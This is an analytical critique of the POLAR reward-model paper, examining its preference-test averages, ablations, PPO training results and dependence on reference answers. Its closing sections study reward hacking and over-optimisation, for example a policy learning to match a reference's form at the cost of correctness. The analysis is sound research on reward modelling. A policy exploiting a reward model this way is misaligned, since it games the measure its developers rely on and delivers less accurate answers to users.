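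Of the two averages, Dou and colleagues published the one less favorable to POLAR. It gives each question the same weight and is less affected by chance, but it mostly measures harmlessness. The plain mean covers the range of tasks more evenly, but it gives 13 reasoning questions as much weight as 1,360 harmlessness questions.

The choice of average also changes how the two sizes of POLAR compare. POLAR-7B leads the smaller model by 2.3 points on the published average, but both have a plain mean of 74.8. Its lead comes mainly from harmlessness, chat and language-processing tasks, and it does worse than the smaller model on several of the small tasks.

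Excluding harmlessness, POLAR-1.8B gets about 786 of the remaining 1,065 or so questions right, and Skywork-27B, without a reference, gets about 723. Of this 63-question lead (5.9 percentage points), 56 questions come from STEM, creative writing and question answering, which together contain only 231 questions. On the other 834, POLAR-1.8B gets just seven more right, a lead of less than one percentage point. Its advantage on this test is therefore large but confined to a few kinds of task, so an average overstates the evidence that it is better in general.

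### What the reference contributes

POLAR learned to use a reference during training, whereas a conventional reward model either works without one or receives it in a format it was not trained on.

Dou and colleagues' prompt for the second case may have made things worse. It shows the assistant a "desired output" and asks it to "provide your own unique response" to the question. The reward model then scores each candidate as the assistant's reply. The prompt doesn't tell the reward model to score closeness to the reference, and the word "unique" could even lead it to penalise a response for being too similar.

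Adding the reference in this way lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy on nine of the twelve tasks and Skywork-27B's on eight. Skywork-27B lost 9.4 points on language-processing tasks, where the sample is large enough that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it gained 7.9 points on coding, and InternLM2-20B gained 8.3 on STEM.

Other researchers have had more success with references. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) compares accuracy with and without a reference answer for each of its legal questions, and finds that references improve it significantly. The paper attributes this to legal answers having a firm basis in statutes and precedents. The models it tests include general language models as well as specially trained reward models, so they are only loosely comparable to POLAR's baselines. Still, the result suggests that other reward models may be able to use references, despite the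 poor results with them in the POLAR paper.

A fairer comparison gives another model the same references and the same training in using them. Dou and colleagues trained additional reward models to separate the effects of the reference and the pretraining, and these allow such a comparison. All of them started from InternLM2.5 and learned from the same human rankings.

| Accuracy (%) | Rankings only | Rankings and references | Full POLAR |
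|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, published average | 63.3 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| 1.8B, STEM | 59.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| 1.8B, creative writing | 57.9 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 7B, published average | 70.8 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| 7B, STEM | 54.8 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| 7B, creative writing | 65.8 | 86.8 | 85.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, the reference raised average accuracy by 5.7 points, and pretraining then lowered it by 0.2. On STEM, full POLAR still beat the model without pretraining, but by only three questions out of 84. At 1.8 billion parameters, the reference added 9.3 points, and pretraining added another 1.4, which is within the margin of error.

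In Dou and colleagues' controls, a reward model given references and 150,000 rankings does about as well as POLAR on this test without being pretrained to tell policies apart. This doesn't support their explanation that POLAR is more accurate because large-scale pretraining teaches it subtle differences between policies. They acknowledge that the models without pretraining are competitive here and base the case for pretraining on reinforcement learning instead, where preference accuracy is a poor guide to a reward model's value.

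The first column shows that the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rankings without references averaged 70.8 per cent, about the same as WorldPM-72B and more than InternLM2-20B. POLAR's advantage over those two models therefore comes partly from the new rankings and partly from the reference.

The reference in this test also contains information about the judge's preferences. On RMB, the reference is the response that GPT-4 scored highest, and GPT-4's scores also decide which of the other two responses should win. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to responses with numbered lists, the reference will tend to contain one, and a reward model that favours candidates similar to the reference will favour lists too, even if it can't judge quality. This helps the reward model less when the reference comes from a source whose preferences differ from the judge's.

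### A baseline that only measures similarity

Dou and colleagues tested whether closeness to the reference is enough by itself to predict human preferences. They used Text-Embedding-3-Large, an OpenAI embedding model, and took the similarity between its embeddings of the candidate and the reference as the reward, with no training on preferences.

The embedding model averaged 65.5 per cent, 8.5 points below POLAR-1.8B. This rules out the simplest explanation of POLAR's accuracy, that any good general measure of similarity would do as well. It doesn't show that policy discrimination explains the gap, because before it was trained on human rankings, POLAR was hardly better than the embedding model.

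Similarity accounts for most of POLAR-7B's gain over the published baseline on STEM and creative writing, the two headline tasks where POLAR's lead looks most impressive. An off-the-shelf embedding model, which measures similarity and does not assess quality, scored 72.9 per cent on STEM, covering 18 of the 26 points between the baseline and POLAR-7B. On creative writing it scored 78.1 per cent, covering 20 of the 28 points. These shares are approximate because the embedding model may have been tested on a slightly different set of questions. It also beat both large conventional reward models on both tasks.

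Similarity predicted preferences poorly on other tasks. The embedding model scored 47.1 per cent on coding, slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because two correct programs can look quite different and a broken one can look almost identical to the reference. It scored exactly 50 per cent on instruction following. POLAR-1.8B scored 65.8 per cent on coding and 73.1 per cent on instruction following, so it evidently detects some differences relevant to quality that the embedding model misses. The version trained on references and rankings without policy discrimination pretraining scored 57.9 and 76.9 per cent. Pretraining may therefore have helped with coding, but the difference is six questions out of 76.

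### Independent checks

Six of POLAR's authors, including Shihan Dou and Enyu Zhou, also worked on RMB. They had known the benchmark well since 2024, which could have influenced choices such as when to stop fine-tuning, though there is no evidence that it did. RMB was public long before POLAR appeared, and WorldPM's first author, Binghai Wang, also worked on it, so POLAR's team was not the only one with inside knowledge. The changes to the test are a greater concern than the shared authorship, because POLAR's team chose to compare the second- and third-place responses and to use the response GPT-4 rated highest as the reference.

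Dou and colleagues thank the NeurIPS area chair and anonymous reviewers for their comments. Searches found no public copy of the reviews or the team's replies on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing, so it is unclear whether a reviewer objected to the treatment of the baselines.

Searches of papers and benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 also found no preference score for POLAR from outside the team. InternLM's code repository for POLAR includes results for language models trained with it, but none for preference accuracy. The model weights and the RMB data are public, so other researchers could repeat the test. A useful version would take every reference from one fixed language model, regardless of how GPT-4 rated its answers, and have people rank the candidates. It would also report the number of questions in each task.

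## Results when language models are trained on POLAR's reward

Dou and colleagues trained four language models against POLAR with PPO, then repeated the training with five conventional reward models. POLAR produced the best average score for all four. Pretraining POLAR hardly affected its preference accuracy but clearly improved the trained models' scores, mostly on benchmarks where another language model grades the answers.

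### One training step

Each training prompt comes with a stored reference. The policy samples a candidate from the prompt alone, and POLAR scores the candidate using the prompt and the reference. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from this score, compares the result with the value function's prediction and adjusts the policy's weights. The reference therefore affects the policy only through the score.

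Suppose the prompt asks for a witty summary of *Dune* and the policy writes the *Game of Thrones* joke, which POLAR-7B scores at −6.92. If the joke is now ten times as probable as at the start of training and β is 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.23, leaving −7.15. If the value function predicted −8.0, the result is 0.85 higher than predicted, so PPO raises the probability of the joke's tokens. Real implementations follow the same principle but apply the penalty token by token.

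POLAR's rewards are harder for PPO's value function to predict than a conventional reward model's. POLAR's scores are comparable only when they share a reference, so candidates may score higher overall with one reference than with another. The value function doesn't receive the reference, so it can't predict this offset, which adds noise to the updates. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. This comparison would cancel the offset if all responses to a prompt shared one reference, but Dou and colleagues report results only for PPO.

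### The setup

The training set has 1.25 million prompts. For each one, a model chosen at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference, and nobody checked it. The starting policies were the instruction-tuned versions of InternLM3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. These models already follow instructions, so the experiments measure how much further training improves them.

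Each run went through the prompts once in batches of 1,024, which makes about 1,220 batches if the policy wrote one response per prompt. Training the largest policy took 72 hours on 64 GPUs. As in the preference test, Dou and colleagues tested each conventional reward model with and without the reference and kept the better result, which was always the one without.

The policies were tested on 20 benchmarks. A language model does all or part of the grading on seven of them. Five of these test general chat (AlignBench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and MT-Bench) and two test instruction following (FollowBench and FoFo). The other 13 cover coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and a program can check their answers. The published average is the plain mean of all 20 scores, so AlignBench and MT-Bench, which use ten-point scales, barely affect it.

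Dou and colleagues say they averaged the results over several random seeds, but they don't give the number of seeds or the spread between runs. The scores look more like they come from single runs. On HumanEval, MBPP, GPQA and MATH-500, all 16 of POLAR-7B's scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, out of 164, 257, 198 and 500 questions. An average of two runs would correspond to a whole number only about half the time. The number of benchmark questions alone gives a margin of error of roughly one point for the gap between two averages, and differences between training runs would widen it by an unknown amount.

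### Results for the four starting models

WorldPM-72B was the strongest conventional reward model in every case. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show POLAR-7B's lead over it by type of benchmark.

| Starting model | Before training | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B | Lead on 7 model-graded benchmarks | Lead on 13 program-checked benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
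| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

POLAR-7B raised the average by 6.0 to 9.0 points and beat WorldPM by 2.1 to 6.7. POLAR-1.8B also beat WorldPM with all four policies, with a fortieth as many parameters. Dou and colleagues call POLAR-7B's advantage over POLAR-1.8B significant. That fits the results for Llama and the larger Qwen model, but for the other two policies the gap is about half a point, well within the margin of error.

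POLAR's lead on program-checked benchmarks is between 2.3 and 3.4 points for every policy. This is good evidence for POLAR, because the style of an answer doesn't affect a program's check of whether it is correct. The lead varies far more on model-graded benchmarks. The Llama result, which Dou and colleagues highlight, is due in large part to AlpacaEval, where the policy scored 72.30 after training with POLAR-7B and 41.16 after training with WorldPM.

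Training with POLAR-7B also lowered fewer benchmark scores. Across the four policies and 20 benchmarks, it lowered 5 of the 80 scores, while training with WorldPM lowered 19. The contrast is sharpest on MMMLU-Lite, a knowledge test in 15 languages. The larger Qwen model's score rose from 60.43 to 64.83 when trained with POLAR-7B, but fell to 54.26 with WorldPM and to 45.71 with InternLM2-Reward-7B.

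Four of the five scores that fell after training with POLAR-7B were Llama's. The largest drop was on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, from 60.73 to 50.73. All seven reward models lowered Llama's MuSR score, but POLAR-7B lowered it most. Llama's score on CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, fell by 1.7 points, and the remaining drops were under one point. Dou and colleagues describe the method as generalising well, but they don't discuss the large drop on MuSR.

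Some of the gains probably come more from the form of the answers than from better reasoning. Llama rose from 46.90 to 67.84 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and from 54.26 to 70.02 on the reasoning tasks in BBH. Training on chat prompts seems unlikely to teach an 8-billion-parameter model that much common sense. A more likely explanation is that the trained policy more often states its choice in a form that the scoring program recognises, which also helps users.

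### What pretraining and references each contribute

POLAR and WorldPM differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one difference. The controls from the preference test are more informative because they share POLAR's starting point and human rankings. Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3-8B using each control as the reward model.

| Reward model | Average with 1.8B reward model | Average with 7B reward model |
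|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Conventional, rankings only | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Rankings and references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |

References added 1.85 points for the smaller reward model and 1.03 for the larger. Pretraining then added 3.15 and 2.42 points, respectively. Both pretraining gains exceed the margin of error of roughly one point, but the larger model's gain from references is about equal to it. Pretraining also improved the trained policy more than using a larger network did. The policy trained with POLAR-1.8B scored 1.84 points higher than the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model without pretraining.

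InternLM3 gained 6.69 points with POLAR-7B. A little under half of that gain (3.24 points) came from ordinary reinforcement learning with a conventional reward model trained on the new rankings. Training with that conventional model produced a better policy than training with Skywork-Reward-27B, whose policy averaged 58.34.

The published scores also show where each ingredient helped.

| Ingredient added | All 20 benchmarks | 7 model-graded | 13 program-checked |
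|---|---|---|---|
| References, 1.8B | +1.85 | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| References, 7B | +1.03 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Pretraining, 1.8B | +3.15 | +6.4 | +1.4 |
| Pretraining, 7B | +2.42 | +5.9 | +0.6 |

At 7 billion parameters, about 85 per cent of the benefit of pretraining came from the seven benchmarks that a language model grades. Pretraining raised scores on four of these, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and FoFo, by 8 to 12 points each. On the other 13 benchmarks, the average gain of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from chance, and the reward model without pretraining produced the better policy on four of them. References, by contrast, helped on program-checked tasks at this size but gave no average benefit on model-graded ones.

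One explanation is favourable to POLAR. Programs cannot grade open-ended tasks, and Dou and colleagues hoped a learned measure of closeness would help most on these tasks. A reward model needs less skill to detect that two numerical answers differ than to judge whether one essay achieves what another does.

Another possible explanation for the gain is that policy discrimination teaches the reward model to recognise how particular models write. The policy would then learn to write like GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, and a language model grading the benchmark may score that style higher. Human grading of the same responses would show how much of the gain people notice, and comparing responses rewritten in a common style would show how much remains once style is held constant, but Dou and colleagues report neither.

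The conventional version was also trained on the same pairs as POLAR, so it apparently saw only the second- and third-ranked responses, not the best one. Developers would normally train a conventional reward model on the best response too, and doing so here might have reduced the apparent benefit of references. Dou and colleagues write that the version with references did better on nearly all tasks, but at 7 billion parameters it did worse on six of the 20. On WildBench, it scored 28.06, compared with 35.49 without references.

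Nobody has published a run that trains a policy against the pretrained-only version of POLAR. Such a run would test the theory most directly, because the score would come from policy discrimination without any human rankings. These experiments also omit the embedding baseline from the preference test, so it is unclear how much a policy would improve if it were rewarded simply for similarity to the reference.

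### Supervised fine-tuning on the same references

Instead of using reinforcement learning, a developer could train the policy to imitate the 1.25 million answers from stronger models. Dou and colleagues tested this supervised fine-tuning on three of the four starting models. InternLM3 scored 56.44, almost exactly the same as before training, compared with 63.18 after reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B. The smaller Qwen model fell from 54.95 to 54.66, and the larger one rose from 64.49 to 65.82.

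Imitation raised some scores and lowered others by large amounts. The smaller Qwen model rose from 37.02 to 56.40 on AlpacaEval but fell from 24.30 to 2.77 on WildBench. Both benchmarks test open-ended chat, so the training must have changed something that they score differently, perhaps response length or format. InternLM3 lost more than 9 points on both BBH and KOR-Bench, a test of applying unfamiliar rules. The larger Qwen model lost 4.3 points on BBH and 12.2 on KOR-Bench, while the smaller one improved on both. Imitation beat POLAR every time on HellaSwag and the reading test DROP.

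The two methods use a reference differently. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the reference, even when the policy would rarely write such a text. The references come from four models that write differently, so the policy has to imitate a mixture of styles. Reinforcement learning chooses among responses the policy already writes, and the KL penalty discourages large changes.

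The result rules out the simplest objection to POLAR, that any use of such good references would have produced the same gains. It is weaker evidence for POLAR's pretraining, because the 7-billion-parameter reward model with references but no pretraining also beat supervised fine-tuning, by 4.32 points of the total 6.74-point gap. Even the conventional version, which used no references during reinforcement learning, beat it by 3.29 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from using reinforcement learning, with or without POLAR. Dou and colleagues don't give the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, and a lower one might have done less damage.

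### Why preference accuracy can mislead

The two 7-billion-parameter reward models that used references were almost equally accurate on the preference test, but the policy trained using the one with pretraining scored 2.42 points higher. Dou and colleagues conclude that preference tests don't measure something important about a reward model.

Preference accuracy still gives some indication of how well a reward model will work in training. Published figures for nine reward models (the two POLAR models, the four controls, InternLM2-Reward-20B, Skywork-Reward-27B and WorldPM) give a rank correlation of 0.80 between preference accuracy and InternLM3's average after training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The least accurate reward model produced the worst policy, and accuracy is a poor guide mainly when choosing among the better reward models.

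Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found much the same with a different benchmark. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones.

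PPO places different demands on a reward model than choosing from a list does. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of learning also depends on the gaps between them. They measure the gaps with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt:

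Var(r) = ½ × E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3.

The policy in the earlier example writes dull, competent and witty summaries with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.45. Another scores them 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 and gives 0 only to nonsense that the policy never writes. Both rank every response correctly and use the same range of scores, but the second has a variance of only 0.0045, so the lower bound on training time with it is 4.6 times as long.

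Razin and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, with a separate reward model as the true standard. One of the reward models was perfectly accurate, but they had deliberately compressed its scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate ones. Across six reward models, the correlation between variance and true improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83. For accuracy on responses from other models, the correlation was −0.51, partly because of the compressed model. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. In longer runs, however, policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

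They also found that reward models that were accurate on a public dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses trained poor policies. POLAR's main preference test doesn't measure accuracy on the policy's own responses, since the responses it uses come from the 14 models in RMB. Two reward models could tie on that test and still differ greatly in how well they rank InternLM3's responses.

Some ranking mistakes are harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score does little harm if it stays below the policy's average reward, because training makes responses with below-average scores less likely. A wrong score also has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response.

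Scoring mediocre responses too low can be a useful mistake. If a policy often writes competent summaries and very rarely writes better, witty ones, training on perfectly correct rewards can first make it write competent summaries nearly all the time. It then produces so few witty ones that progress stalls. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that this delay can be arbitrarily long and that giving the mediocre response the lowest score avoids it. Policy discrimination might also help avoid the delay, because its ideal score is low for responses typical of the other models in the pool, and many of those are probably mediocre. This is speculation, but researchers could test it with the released weights.

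Shang and colleagues also built a version of accuracy that ignores the harmless mistakes they identified. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy predicted training results much less well for their reward models than for the nine in the POLAR comparison, which vary more in design.

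Other research suggests that the choice of test matters as much as the formula. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained over 60 per cent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that accuracy on a more specialised test matched policy quality more closely, and calls the mismatch between the two the "proxy gap". But training against a reward model can expose faults that tests on fixed responses miss. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model did about equally well at choosing the best of several responses, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO.

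Dou and colleagues don't report POLAR's reward variance or its accuracy on the policy's own responses, so these theories can't yet explain why pretraining helped. Both are easy to measure. To compare reward variance, a researcher could sample several responses per prompt from InternLM3, score them with POLAR and with the version without pretraining, and put the scores on a common scale.

### Other possible explanations for POLAR's lead

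References gave POLAR information from stronger models that the conventional reward models couldn't use effectively. For InternLM3, this information alone doesn't seem to explain POLAR's lead over WorldPM. In the control with references but no pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 60.76, about level with WorldPM's 60.49, so the lead is close to the amount that pretraining added. There was no such control for Llama, where the lead was largest.

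POLAR may also have benefited from familiar prompts. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped significantly when a reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. POLAR and its controls avoided this problem because the prompts in their human rankings came mostly from the same two public datasets as those used in reinforcement learning. WorldPM, the best of the conventional models, had been fine-tuned on one of these datasets, UltraFeedback. Familiar prompts could help explain why the 7-billion-parameter control without references trained a better policy than Skywork-Reward-27B, despite being slightly less accurate on the preference test.

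Malik and colleagues saw a similar drop when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. POLAR shows no sign of this problem. It is based on InternLM2.5, but its largest gain was with Llama as the policy.

The experiments don't cleanly test unfamiliar policies, however, because the policy pool included three of the four starting models and 78 checkpoints of the fourth's base model. The references did come from models outside the pool. A later run in the InternLM repository is a better test, because its starting model, Qwen3-8B, wasn't in the pool either. Qwen3-8B's scores rose on all 18 benchmarks after it was trained with POLAR on a public set of answers from DeepSeek-R1. Gains were large on WildBench (58.43 to 72.09) and the coding test MBPP (83.66 to 93.00), but tiny on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (75.52 to 75.83). InternLM gives only the scores before and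 after training, so we can't tell whether another reward model would have done as well.

The controls also don't match POLAR's computing budget. The versions without POLAR's pretraining were trained directly from InternLM2.5 on the human rankings, while POLAR-7B first trained on another 3.6 trillion tokens. Comparing POLAR-7B with WorldPM doesn't control for computing either. WorldPM has ten times as many parameters, but if each of its 15 million preference pairs were 4,000 tokens long, training on them would have taken about a sixth of the computing used for POLAR-7B's pretraining.

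Two further controls would test whether the benefit comes from policy discrimination, which means learning which model wrote which answer. One would train InternLM2.5 to predict the next token on the same 3.6 trillion tokens before fine-tuning it on the rankings with references. The other would use the same amount of compute on preference pairs that a language model had labelled. If either matched POLAR's 63.18 on InternLM3, the benefit would come from the extra text or compute instead.

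## Dependence on the reference answer and resistance to reward hacking

POLAR rewards a policy for matching one stored reference per prompt, so the reward depends heavily on what counts as a match. Dou and colleagues publish two examples in which POLAR-7B scores several candidates against the same reference. It ranks the candidates sensibly in both, but scores an exact copy of the reference far above an equally good answer that differs from it.

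### The two scored examples

The first prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The reference is one sentence giving the answer, 3.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.690 |
| Same answer, sentence rearranged | −1.341 |
| Spells out the letters, counts 3, answers 3 | −6.476 |
| Spells out the letters, counts 2, answers 3 | −9.289 |
| Copy of the reference with "2" in place of "3" | −9.523 |
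| Spells out the letters, counts 3, answers 2 | −9.562 |
| Rearranged sentence with "2" in place of "3" | −9.929 |
| Spells out the letters, counts 2, answers 2 | −10.937 |

POLAR-7B scores every fully correct answer above every flawed one. Changing a single digit in the reference lowers the score by 10.2 points, while rearranging the sentence lowers it by 2.0, so the model does far more here than compare wording. It also gives a lower score to the candidate that reaches the right answer after a miscount.

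The sizes of the gaps are less reassuring. The candidate that spells out the letters is correct, and some readers would prefer it, but it scores 7.2 points below the copy. Getting the answer wrong as well would lower its score by only another 3.1 to 4.5 points, so the difference in form affects this candidate's score more than correctness does.

The *Dune* example shows a similar pattern. The *Game of Thrones* joke scores 7.4 points below an exact copy but only 3.4 above the worst summary. Copying most of the reference does little to raise the score if the rest is wrong. The near-copy with magic and dark wizards changes three words and scores 8.2 points below the exact copy.

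InternLM has also published scores for the strawberry question with a longer reference, which includes the letter count. This reverses the ranking of the two kinds of correct answer. POLAR-7B gives −2.01 to a candidate that counts the letters as the reference does, in slightly different wording, and −6.71 to the plain one-sentence answer. One wrong answer that spells out the letters scores −7.13, only 0.43 points below the correct short answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 60 per cent probability that the correct answer is preferred.

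### What a policy learns from these scores

The policy doesn't receive the reference, so it can copy the wording only by chance. If a policy gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce a 10-token reference about one time in three, but a 100-token reference only about once in 38,000 attempts. Exact copies should therefore be common only for short answers, where they do little harm if the reference is right. Dou and colleagues made only one pass through their prompts. Over several passes, a policy could begin to memorise references, and a bonus of 7 points would strongly reinforce that.

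In a single pass, a policy can still learn the form that references usually take, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a small policy answers the strawberry question correctly 95 per cent of the time when it spells out the letters and 60 per cent of the time when it answers at once. With the short reference, the scores in the table give an average reward of −6.7 for spelling out the letters and −4.8 for answering at once. Training would favour answering at once, despite its lower accuracy, as long as those answers were right more than 38 per cent of the time. With InternLM's longer reference, the same policy would average about −2.3 for spelling out the letters and −8.4 for answering at once.

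The accuracies in this example are invented, but the incentive follows from the published scores. A developer should therefore write references in whichever form the policy answers most reliably. The models that wrote the references for POLAR's experiments probably showed their working on harder problems, which would help explain why mathematics benchmark scores rose.

On long, open-ended tasks, almost no candidate comes close to the reference, so the bonus for copying hardly matters. The policy learns from the smaller differences among the other candidates, which POLAR-7B ranked sensibly in the *Dune* example. Some of those differences are accidental, since one good joke may score higher if the reference is about beaches, and another if it is about family feuds. The more good answers a prompt has, the less a single reference reveals about the rest. Over 1.25 million prompts, accidental matches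 should mostly cancel out, but habits that the references share, including their style, won't.

### Limits set by the reference

It isn't evident how a candidate that improves on its reference could score higher than a copy of that reference. The fine-tuning rankings never include such a candidate, and a copy scored highest in both published examples. Nothing in the network's design caps the score at that level, so a better answer might still score higher. Anyone with the released weights could test this by using the humourless *Dune* summary as the reference and scoring the witty ones against it.

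This limit probably had little effect on Dou and colleagues' results, because their policies were weaker than most of the models that wrote the references. It matters more to a developer whose policy already matches the best model available. That developer would have to either pay people to write better references or use the policy's own best answers, which another judge would have to select.

A policy can still become more accurate than its references if their errors are scattered. Suppose 10 per cent of the reference answers to questions like the strawberry one give 2 instead of 3, and POLAR scores agreement with either number the same way. Always answering 3 in the rearranged sentence would score about −2.2 on average, and always answering 2 would score about −9.1. The policy can't predict which references are wrong, so the right answer remains its best choice.

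Errors shared by many references are more dangerous. If more than half the references gave 2, the same scores would train the policy to answer 2. Language models are known to miscount letters, and nobody checked the references in POLAR's training runs. Fine-tuning on human rankings may have made POLAR less sensitive to a wrong reference, but Dou and colleagues report no test of this.

### Several references, and references from other prompts

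Dou and colleagues acknowledge that POLAR depends on references and suggest two remedies. The first is to use several references per prompt, which they expect to make the reward less variable, especially on open-ended tasks. They don't test this, but the two published versions of the strawberry question give an idea of the effect. The candidates below are the same in both versions, except that one version writes the letter counts as words.

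| Candidate | Short reference | Reference with the count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, correct | 0.69 | −6.71 | −3.0 |
| Spells out the letters, correct | −6.48 | −2.01 | −4.2 |
| Spells out the letters, right answer after a miscount | −9.29 | −7.11 | −8.2 |
| One sentence, wrong | −9.52 | −10.82 | −10.2 |

Averaging the scores from the two references puts the two correct answers 1.2 points apart and at least 4 points above the flawed ones. The averaged scores depend more on correctness than on form, which was not true of the scores from either reference alone.

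Taking the highest score instead of the average could help on prompts with many good answers, because a candidate would need to match only one reference. However, POLAR's scores aren't comparable across references, so the maximum might mostly reflect whichever reference tends to produce the highest scores. Averaging avoids this problem because each reference's offset affects all candidates equally. With either method, four references for each of 1.25 million prompts would require generating 5 million answers, and references from the same few models would still have similar tendencies.

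The second remedy is to borrow references from other prompts with a similar reasoning structure. Dou and colleagues say that in preliminary explorations, POLAR could still score correct responses higher with such a reference, but they give no numbers. If this holds up, one carefully written solution could serve many problems. It would also mean that POLAR was judging correctness largely from its own knowledge, because the borrowed reference answers a different question. That would protect the policy from errors in the reference but expose it to gaps in POLAR's knowledge, the usual weakness of a conventional reward model. Comparing accuracy with matching, borrowed and random references would show how much POLAR relies on the reference and how much on its own knowledge.

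### What the benchmark results reveal about reward hacking

InternLM's claim that POLAR significantly reduces reward hacking rests on the final benchmark scores of trained policies. Those scores are relevant because a policy that heavily exploited POLAR would probably have scored lower on tests graded by a program.

However, a final score doesn't show how a policy changed during training. If two policies train for the same number of steps and one ends up better, its reward model may have been harder to exploit, or may have improved the policy faster, and the policy would have got worse with further training. The other policy may have peaked halfway through and then got worse, or may still have been improving when training stopped. Dou and colleagues don't publish reward curves, KL divergences or intermediate scores for these runs, so we can't tell which of these happened.

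### How to measure over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the standard experiment. Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

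The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score mostly kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted two formulas for the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses and the proxy selects the highest-scoring one. The constants α and β describe the proxy, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. α mainly sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

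These formulas make the claim about POLAR testable. With the same policy and optimiser, POLAR should have a smaller β than a conventional reward model, or at least a later and higher peak. The optimiser has to be the same because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress.

They fitted the best-of-n formula with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If this also holds for POLAR, the KL penalty can keep a run short of its peak but can't raise the peak.

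Part of the over-optimisation comes from noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any proxy gain that is real equals

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

When POLAR chooses among several responses, accidental resemblance to the reference is noise of this kind. If it varies as much as true quality does, half of the gain in POLAR's score is a gain in true quality. Averaging the scores from four references would raise that share to 80 per cent if the accidental resemblances were independent. Such noise shrinks the gain, but Gao and colleagues point out that it can't by itself make the true score fall. A fall requires a more systematic error in the proxy, such as favouring a style.

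Correcting one known bias may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

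*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* connects the useful amount of optimisation to the number of labels. In its simplified model, a policy that may move a KL divergence of K from its start, guided by M comparisons, can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

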